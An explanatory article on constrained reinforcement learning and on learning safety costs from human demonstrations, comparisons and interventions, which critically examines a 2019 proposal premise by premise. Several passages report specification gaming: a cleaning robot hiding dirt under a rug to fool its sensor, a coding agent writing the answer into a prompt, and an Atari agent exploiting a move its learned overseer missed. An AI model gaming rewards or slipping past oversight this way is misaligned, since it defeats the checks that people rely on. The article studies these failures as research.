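# Constrained reinforcement learning with safety requirements learned from human data

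## Reinforcement learning, constraints and learning from people

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost, usually a tally of unsafe events, under a limit. Engineers normally specify both the reward and the cost by hand. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed learning the cost from human data instead, using existing methods for learning rewards. Understanding this proposal requires some of the mathematics of decisions under constraints and some familiarity with methods for inferring what people want from what they do or choose.

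### Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, this setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a deterministic policy.

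A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Since the policy and the environment can both involve chance, the agent tries to maximize the expected return:

J(π) = the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three successive steps at the right temperature are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

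### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions added. Each cost function c(s, a) has its own threshold d, the largest amount of cost that the constraint allows. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. With one cost the problem is:

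maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here C(π) is the expected discounted total of the cost, computed exactly as J(π) is, with c in place of r.

A hospital delivery robot might have a choice of two routes. The short route runs through a ward and earns a reward of 10, but on average it brings 4 close passes to patients, each with a cost of 1. The long route goes round the outside, earns 6 and has no cost. If the expected cost per trip can be at most 1, always taking the short route breaks the constraint, while always taking the long route leaves the allowance unused. The best policy is to take the short route with probability ¼, for an expected cost of ¼ × 4 = 1 and an expected reward of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7. Altman showed that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic best policy.

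The constraint applies to the expected cost, which is an average over all trips, so the robot in the example satisfies it even though its trips through the ward average four times the threshold. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a soft constraint in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A hard constraint sets the threshold at the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, so that no trajectory may exceed it. Engineers sometimes also need a limit on every step, because exceeding the torque limit once can permanently damage a robot arm, even if its average torque is low.

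### Occupancy measures

Much of the theory of CMDPs becomes simpler with a change of variable. Instead of describing a policy by what the agent does in each state, one can describe it by how often the agent ends up in each state doing each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each pair of state and action:

x(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

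In the hospital, the pair "at the entrance, take the short route" has an occupancy of ¼, and "at the entrance, take the long route" has ¾.

The expected reward at any one step is a sum over all the pairs, each pair's reward times the chance that the agent is at that pair just then. Add these sums up over all steps and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The reward r(s, a) is the same number in all of them, so it comes out as a common factor, and what it multiplies is x(s, a). The same goes for the cost:

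J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

where Σ means the sum over every pair of state and action. Both totals are therefore linear in the occupancy measure: a pair that the agent visits twice as often contributes twice as much.

Neither total is linear in the policy itself. Suppose the robot enters the ward with probability p and, once inside, cuts the corner by the beds with probability q. The expected number of cut corners is p × q, so doubling both probabilities quadruples it. That product is a single number in the occupancy measure, the frequency with which the robot is in the ward and cuts the corner.

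Not every set of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers must not be negative, and they must respect the flow of the process: visits to a state have to equal the starts there plus the (discounted) arrivals from elsewhere. These conditions are linear as well. The CMDP thus becomes a linear program, a kind of optimization problem for which standard solvers exist. A solver returns the best x, and the policy follows by division, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out:

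π(a|s) = x(s, a) / (the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′)

In states that the agent never reaches, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

Many papers multiply x by (1 − γ) so that its values add up to 1, like probabilities, in a task that never ends. The threshold must then be multiplied by the same factor. The linear program suits small problems because it requires known transition probabilities and one variable per state-action pair. The usual tool for large problems is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the cost.

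### Inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far take the reward function as given and look for behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person or expert agent doing the task acceptably. For example, one might watch somebody work a heater by hand for a week and infer the temperature they like. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there is always more than one.

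A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one in the demonstrations. In lecture notes, Martin adds that a reward function R and its multiple 5R lead to the same behavior, since multiplying every total by five does not change which is largest. Shaping can also change the reward function without changing which behavior is best. For example, the robot might gain 3 points for entering a certain room and lose 3 when it leaves. If every trip begins and ends outside the room, and there is no discounting, each trip's total stays the same.

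The true reward is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not single it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that this holds even with perfect information about optimal behavior. The problem is harder when the constraint is also unknown, because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why methods for inferring constraints generally assume that the reward is known.

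An IRL method therefore needs some further principle for choosing among the candidates, and it has to cope with demonstrators who are not perfectly consistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the one on which much later work builds. They give up the assumption that the demonstrator always takes the best trajectory. Each trajectory τ instead has a probability that rises with its total reward R(τ):

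P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where exp(R) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the model gives the routes probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The demonstrator mostly takes the best route and sometimes does not, and a small loss of reward is a commoner lapse than a large one.

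The name comes from how the formula is derived. Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by features, such as miles of highway or number of sharp left turns, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of these, which adds no preference among routes beyond what the averages require. That distribution has the exponential form above.

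Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The procedure compares the demonstrators' average features with the averages the model predicts with its current weights, and moves each weight in the direction of the difference until the two sets of averages agree. For example, if the demonstrators drive more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up.

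Because the formula compares whole trajectories, routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities no matter how the roads branch. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model that assigns probabilities at each junction separately. Given three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, the junction-by-junction model gives the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each of them a third. (Where the environment itself is random, the formula also multiplies in the probabilities of the transitions along the way, as an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behavior.)

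They fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72%.

The exponential form removes part of the ambiguity, because R and 5R now imply different probabilities for the same route. Multiplying the three rewards above by five raises the best route's probability from 67% to over 99%, so how often the demonstrator strays from that route gives information about the scale of the reward. Shaping still can't be detected, because it doesn't change the totals. For demonstrators who are random in this way, Cao and colleagues showed that the reward can be recovered up to a constant, given demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

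### Learning from preference comparisons

People can often recognize good behavior they could not demonstrate. Few can steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts came closer. A preference comparison is a person's judgment of which of two behaviors or answers is better.

To turn such judgments into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

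P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the scores are equal. Chess rating systems use the same idea to estimate the odds of a win from the gap between two players' ratings.

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.368, so the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

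In practice the scores are unknown and must be learned from the comparisons. A neural network takes in a behavior or an answer and outputs a score, and training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, to which the network gave a lower probability, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is larger.

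*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this to agents in Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. A clip's score was the sum of the learned rewards over its steps. While the agent practiced maximizing the learned reward, people compared clips of its latest behavior, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. The fitting allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach novel behaviors such as the backflip.

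### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from preference comparisons. Its best-known use is now in language models, where the state is the user's prompt and the action is the entire answer. Each episode usually lasts a single step, so discounting has no effect.

Lambert divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions at all. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, which is the Bradley-Terry score network, itself usually a language model altered to put out one number. In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The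 objective in this last step is:

maximize the expected value of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the learned score of answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty for that movement. With an average score of 2, a divergence of 5 and β = 0.1, the objective is 1.5. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀.

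OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of the pipeline, and OpenAI reused its method for the first ChatGPT. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Current models go through many more rounds, and RLHF is one of several stages. Another is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

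## The proposal to learn constraints from human data

The proposal grew out of work on safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try dangerous things. For example, a factory robot at the start of training may flail about and hit someone nearby. Such mistakes do no damage in a simulator, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected developers to train more agents in the real world because interactions with people are hard to simulate.

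They proposed constrained RL as the standard formalism for the problem, without favoring a particular algorithm. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that limits on cost are a natural way to do so. To measure progress, they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Simple hand-written rules determine the costs. By default, the cost is 1 for a step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

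### The objection that constraints only move the problem

Some safety researchers doubted that constraints were important. Many researchers cared most about alignment, the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves as its user intends. Rewards often go wrong because designers write down something slightly different from what they want, and they can make the same mistake when they write cost functions for constraints. If they do, as Ray and colleagues put the objection, constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

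Suppose the hospital robot's engineers limit how many times it can pass close to patients but forget about fire doors. The robot could then park in front of a fire door all afternoon without exceeding its limit.

The mathematics supports the objection. In the hospital example, subtracting the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 gives the short route 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the long route. The best constrained policy, which mixes the two routes, is therefore also optimal for the single reward r − c. In general, a best constrained policy is optimal for r − λc for some weight λ, so a mistake in c affects behavior just as a mistake in r does.

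"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) had already distinguished accidents caused by a wrong objective from accidents that happen during learning. Constrained RL was meant to address accidents during learning, while the critics were asking about accidents caused by a wrong objective.

### The reply

Ray and colleagues answered that designers did not have to write the costs themselves. Much alignment research already derived rewards from human data, and they saw no reason why the same techniques could not also derive costs. Two of them had each worked on one part of this proposal in 2017. Amodei co-authored the experiments with comparisons of video clips, and Achiam developed an algorithm for constrained RL.

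Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. Safety requirements are naturally limits, separate from the task.
2. Hand-written specifications leave things out.
3. Techniques that learn reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions.
4. (Conjecture) Splitting "do" from "don't" makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry from one task to another.
5. (Conjecture) The split also makes agents meet those requirements more robustly.

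They called these claims conjectures and ran no experiment with learned costs. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), repeats the argument almost word for word. The conjectures matter because developers could instead use the same human data to learn a single reward for everything. Apart from the general argument for limits, the conjectures are the only reasons offered for learning a separate cost.

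### Premise 1: safety requirements are limits

A designer who discourages hazards with a penalty has to guess its size because, as Ray and colleagues point out, nobody can check before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

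They also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold is meant to be set at that point. The constrained approach has since become common, and Wachi, Shen and Sui describe it as prevalent in safe RL.

Ray and colleagues cite NASA's safety requirements in support, but NASA requires more than staying within a limit. According to NASA's *System Safety* page, an adequately safe system meets a minimum tolerable level of safety and is also as safe as reasonably practicable. Everett (2026) explains in *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"* that a system meets the second condition when any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate loss of performance.

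In a CMDP, all costs below the threshold are equally acceptable. Suppose the short route through the ward earned 6.01 and the long one 6. The best policy would still send the robot through the ward on a quarter of its trips, causing an average of one close pass per trip for an average extra reward of 0.0025. Few hospital managers would want that many close passes for so small a gain. The premise therefore holds for the minimum level of safety but leaves out the rest of what engineers mean by the term.

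To find out how much this matters for a given hazard, researchers could show the people responsible pairs of agents that both meet the limit, one with a lower cost and a slightly lower reward. If they are indifferent to the lower cost, there is a saturation point. If they keep giving up reward for it, a threshold alone doesn't accurately describe what they want.

### Premise 2: written specifications leave things out

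Ray and colleagues accept the premise, from the alignment research they are responding to, that a designer may forget to penalize some unsafe behavior or accidentally reward a harmful one.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to clean up four pieces of dirt, with a reward based on how many squares a sensor did not register as dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor reading was the same either way. The trained robot covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and 1 for ending with undelivered dirt in hand, and subtracted twice the cost from the reward. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, but it had also learned from recordings of honest cleaning, so the cost may not account for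 all of the improvement.

Osei could write that cost because the world was tiny and its exploits were known. Coding agents have far more ways to exploit a task. A speaker at the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) described asking one to improve a prompt for a toy planning problem, and the agent wrote the answer into the prompt. It would be easy to write a cost for that exploit now, but only because someone has already seen it.

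Even so, explicit constraints have advantages. Engineers can read them, argue about them and sometimes prove that a system obeys them. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined formal constraints with proofs that learning stays safe, and its agents avoided unsafe shortcuts even where the reward was wrong. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the 2019 paper with the idea that constraints may also make specifications easier to write. Benchmark designers still write constraints by hand. For example, all five constraint types in *CRAX* (2026), such as speed limits and forbidden regions, are explicit formulas.

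Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers have procedures for finding hazards, setting requirements and checking that a system meets them. Achiam argues in his thesis that AI researchers should not ignore these methods just because specifying behavior is hard.

Written lists of safety requirements are almost certainly incomplete, but the argument for learning constraints depends on the stronger claim that learned costs miss less. In a fair comparison, one team would do a standard hazard analysis and another would spend the same number of hours collecting human judgments. Outsiders would then search for harmful behavior that each resulting cost allows. The incompleteness of written lists would support the argument only if the written cost allowed more harmful behavior than the learned one.

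### Premise 3: techniques that learn rewards can learn costs

Costs have the same mathematical form as rewards, so a network that can learn rewards from judgments of which clip is better can also learn costs from judgments of which clip is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) cites several later methods that infer constraints this way, using the Bradley-Terry model.

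Ray and colleagues use the word "straightforwardly" to introduce this step, which is too strong. Comparisons reveal differences in score, which are enough for a reward, but a constraint also needs an absolute level. If two trips have costs of 0.5 and 1.5 and the threshold is 1, only the first is acceptable. Adding 1 to both costs makes both trips unacceptable but leaves every comparison unchanged. Demonstrations are limited in a different way, because people who behave acceptably provide few examples of what is forbidden. Learning without such examples was still a research topic in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

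More data of the right kind might fill those gaps. The objection that a learned cost inherits every fault of a learned reward is harder to answer. Raters make mistakes and can judge only what they see, so the network has to guess about situations that no rater saw. An agent trained to find high reward at low estimated cost will find some of it where these guesses are too low.

Suppose there are 100 shortcuts through the hospital ward, each with a true cost of 4. A cost model gets 99 of them right and gives the last one a cost of 0. Its average error is only 0.04, but a robot with a threshold of 1 can take the last shortcut on every trip, at four times the allowed cost. If the hospital checks compliance with the same model, it will see a cost of 0. An engineer might notice such a gap in a hand-written rule, but gaps in a neural network are much harder to spot.

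Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If a designer penalizes the behavior an agent would otherwise choose, the agent's next-best choice may be the most similar behavior that avoids the penalty. The article applies the same concern to exclusions based on a set of human-made examples, and predicts that the problem will recur each time the agent gains new options. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether enough examples could let an AI infer unstated restrictions without simply learning to manipulate the human.

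On this view, Ray and colleagues have moved the problem a second time, from the cost function to the human data, and they do not address this. The best available answer is that relying on human data is still better than relying on a hand-written cost function, because people recognize harms they would not have thought to list and can keep judging the agent's latest behavior as training goes on. That may be true, but it has to be tested by training an agent against a learned cost while measuring the true cost separately. If the true cost rises above the threshold while the learned cost stays below it, the objection holds for that system. If both stay below the threshold even under long training, the faults inherited from the human data are tolerable in that system.

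### Premise 4: the split makes requirements easier to learn and transfer

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for separating "do" from "don't". Learning algorithms generally need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem, because they search a narrower and more useful set of solutions, and this separation could be such a structure. They also expect prohibitions to still apply when the task changes. A reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for learning to assemble doodads, but a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the agent is building.

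Splitting the objective into a reward and a cost narrows the search only with a further assumption, such as a known reward or a cost that depends on only a few features. Without one, two unknown functions leave at least as much freedom as a single unknown function.

The rule "do not strike a human" transfers easily to new settings when it is written as a sentence. A cost model trained in a widget factory, however, is a network fitted to what happened there, and it may have learned to assign a high cost to fast movement near one particular workbench. Some prohibitions also depend on the task. "Do not cut a human" is sensible for a factory robot but not for a surgical robot, which Ray and colleagues list among the possible uses of RL.

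If the conjecture is right, a cost function learned on one task will prevent more violations on a second task than a single reward function learned from the same amount of data. The conjecture would be wrong if the transferred cost function prevented no more violations than the reward function, or if people had to label nearly as much new data as they would when starting from scratch.

### Premise 5: the split makes agents meet requirements more robustly

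Ray and colleagues give only the two grounds above for both conjectures, and neither is very relevant to robustness. The car example offers better support. A fixed fine stops working when trips become more profitable, while an adjustable one rises until collisions are rare enough. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tests, methods with an adjustable weight mostly kept the cost near its limit. Adjusting the weight protects against choosing it badly, but not against a wrong cost function.

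Osei's cleaning robot shows the difference exactly. In that world, every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered or counted once in the cost:

sensor's gain = pieces delivered + cost

If a hard limit keeps the cost of every episode at or below K, the robot must deliver at least the sensor's gain minus K. With a gain of 4 and a limit of 1, it delivers at least 3 pieces. Osei proved this but trained only with the fixed penalty. If a learned cost replaces the exact one and misses m of the bad events, the guarantee drops to the gain minus K minus m. In this example, three misses reduce it to zero.

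An adjustable weight can make the agent less safe than a fixed penalty would. When a cost model underestimates some unsafe behavior, the estimated cost appears to be below the limit, so the weight falls. The agent can then do more of the other unsafe things that the model scores correctly, up to the limit, whereas a fixed penalty would have kept discouraging them.

One could test the conjecture directly by training two agents with the same learned cost, one with a limit on it and the other with a fixed penalty for it, and comparing their true costs at equal reward as training continues. It is right if the agent with the limit stays safer for longer.

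### The test they recommended

Ray and colleagues ended by recommending research that combines constrained RL with inverse reinforcement learning, human preferences and similar techniques. They suggested using Safety Gym to study whether these combinations efficiently train agents to satisfy implicitly specified safety requirements. OpenAI listed the same combination, for both rewards and costs, as one of three open problems.

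Ray and colleagues did not set out a procedure, but their benchmark can be used to test the idea. Researchers can hide its hand-written cost from the agent, supply human demonstrations or comparisons instead, and use the hidden cost only to score the result. The three measures proposed for ordinary constrained RL still apply: the final reward, the final cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. Researchers would also need to measure the amount of human data used, to assess efficiency.

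A hidden cost can score only requirements that someone has managed to write down. Knocking over a simulated vase is easy to define, but a method that learns to avoid it may still miss harms that nobody can put into a formula. Achiam later called Safety Gym's hazards crude and unrepresentative of those that real systems face. Achiam added that even the best constrained RL algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

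## What makes a safety requirement implicit

A safety requirement is implicit when the agent isn't given it in writing and has to infer it from what people do, choose or label. The same rule can be explicit for one agent and implicit for another. For example, Safety Gym defines its hazards with formulas, but an agent that never receives those formulas can learn the rules only from people.

A more exact definition compares two sets of policies. Let W contain every policy that the written specification allows. Let A contain every policy that the people responsible for the agent would accept if they saw how it behaves and understood the consequences. A policy that is in W but not in A breaks an implicit requirement. The hospital robot that parks in front of a fire door all afternoon follows such a policy. In a CMDP, the specification may lack the cost function, the threshold or both. For example,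 engineers may tell the robot to count close passes without setting a limit.

Implicit requirements come in three kinds:

1. **Omitted:** someone could easily have written the requirement but did not. "Do not block fire doors" is one.
2. **Tacit:** people follow the requirement but cannot state it precisely. Nurses slow down near an unsteady patient, but few could specify the distance, the speed or what counts as unsteady.
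3. **Unforeseen:** nobody has thought of the requirement because the situation is new. Builders might lay a temporary oxygen hose across a corridor, where the robot must not stop on it.

Human data can reveal omitted requirements, but so can a good interview or a hazard analysis. Data have a clearer advantage with tacit requirements, because people's behavior contains information that they could not put into words. Unforeseen requirements have no direct examples, so data help only if the new case resembles an old one or if somebody is still watching when it arises.

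### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

A learner has to infer from demonstrations what people were avoiding. This works only if the demonstrator could have broken the rule and gained by it. Suppose a hospital porter's reward is 2 points higher for taking a shortcut through a ward than for going round. Under the maximum-entropy model, a porter with no rule against the shortcut would take it 88% of the time. The chance of avoiding it three times in a row would be below 0.2%, so a porter who does so is probably following a rule. If the shortcut were instead worth 5 points less, a porter with no rule would avoid it on all three trips 98% of the time, and the demonstrations would be almost no evidence of a rule. Constraint inference algorithms automate this kind of reasoning.

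Comparisons rely on raters recognizing a harm when they see it, so they suit tacit requirements well. A nurse who cannot define "too fast near a patient" can still tell which of a robot's two approaches to a patient was worse. However, the two behaviors must differ in how well they meet the requirement. A cost model cannot learn about fire doors from clips of a robot crossing a ward if no fire door is in view.

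Unlike comparisons, safe/unsafe labels set an absolute standard for safety. Ray and colleagues mention a definition in which people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe state. This assumes that the labeler can see the danger in a single state, but a photograph of a robot one meter from a patient, for example, does not show whether the robot is slowing down.

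### Interventions

A person who stops an agent from doing something dangerous also produces a label. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used such labels in a training method and tried it on three Atari games. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and blocked unacceptable actions before they took effect. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the rest of the training.

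Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker had done much worse in Road Runner, where a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to do this that that Blocker did not recognize, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

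In this method a catastrophe is whatever the overseer finds unacceptable, so in principle this definition covers all three kinds of implicit requirement. However, the experiments tested only catastrophes that the researchers had chosen in advance and could state in a sentence, such as moving the Pong paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Two of the researchers acted as the overseers. The experiments showed that a network can learn a simple rule from interventions, but not that it can learn a rule nobody could have written down.

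Interventions also require the overseer to notice the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. When the overseer does not intervene, the action may have been safe or the overseer may have missed the danger.

Learning a safety requirement from interventions takes more human time when the agent already behaves well, because it attempts fewer catastrophes. The human time needed is the time per label, times the number of frames per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would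 take 110 days.

Some later methods require less of the overseer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that treats each human takeover as a negative reward, so the person's correction need not be close to the best action.

### The state of the surroundings

People also leave evidence in the places where they live and work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a household robot whose owner tells it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in between. The owner has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, which suggests the owner cares about it.

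Their algorithm considers possible reward functions for the owner, simulates the past under each, and favors the ones that make the present state likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(τ | θ) over all pasts τ that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and θ is the weights in the owner's reward function. Suppose a person who did not care about the vase would break it on 20% of crossings. The vase would then survive ten crossings with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so finding it intact is good evidence of care. After one crossing, it is weak evidence, because the vase would survive 80% of the time anyway.

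In small grid worlds, the robot added the inferred reward to its instructions and walked around the vase. The method could also distinguish changes people mind from changes they don't. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in one place, while Shah and colleagues' robot left it running.

The algorithm needs to know how the environment works, and the researchers hand-picked the features that could matter. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. This is progress on scale, but reproducing a skill is different from learning what is prohibited.

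Surroundings can even reveal some requirements that nobody foresaw. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. Most people have never seen one, but they take care not to knock it down because somebody has obviously put effort into it. The inference fails where no human effort was involved. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want to keep it.

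### A written reward as evidence

A written reward function can itself be evidence of requirements that its author left out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward that works well in the environments they have in mind. In symbols:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × U)

U is the expected true reward of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and k is larger for designers who are better at writing rewards. The robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and uses this formula to update their probabilities.

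In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The training environment has no lava, so two candidate true rewards that differ only in their score for lava give the same U for every reward the designer could have written. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for one over the other, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

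The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing lava would lose it 10 points, and a path through the lava saves 2 points. That path is 1 point better on average but 8 points worse in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. It mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, which could mistake lava for the target.

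The robot avoids lava because its instructions do not cover lava, not because it has learned that lava is dangerous. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask their designers about such cases. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers give more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, and its method combines these rewards as observations of one intention.

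### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a porter always uses the east elevator because the west one was out of order years ago. Nobody would object if the robot used the west one, so by the definition there is no requirement. But the porter's trips look exactly like those of someone obeying a rule. Data from other porters would help show that this is only a habit, unless they all picked it up too.

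If the porters never visit the basement, it may be off limits or they may have no business there. Under the definition, the answer depends on whether managers would object to a robot in the basement, which the porters' trips don't reveal. Shah and colleagues tested such a case by moving the vase far from any route the owner would sensibly take. Their robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase and walked through it. When the robot did not know where the owner had started, it had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it went around the vase.

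If the speed limit is 50 km/h and nearly everyone drives at 54, a learner will infer a limit of about 54. Other drivers might accept a self-driving car that drives at 54, but a regulator might not. The set A depends on whose acceptance counts, and the developer has to decide that before collecting any data.

Avoiding a hazard that is absent from all the data, like the lava, is still an implicit requirement if people would object to the hazard as soon as they understood it. In some new situations, though, people may disagree, or their answers may depend on how the question is worded. Then there is no settled requirement for a learner to find, and someone has to decide what the requirement should be.

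### The case for writing requirements down

People can inspect, dispute and amend a written requirement. Constrained RL also makes some requirements easier to write, as Julien Roy and colleagues showed for video-game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They first tried penalties, testing seven sizes for each requirement. Of the 49 combinations for the marker and lava requirements, 2 produced an agent that met both and did the task well, but none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements did.

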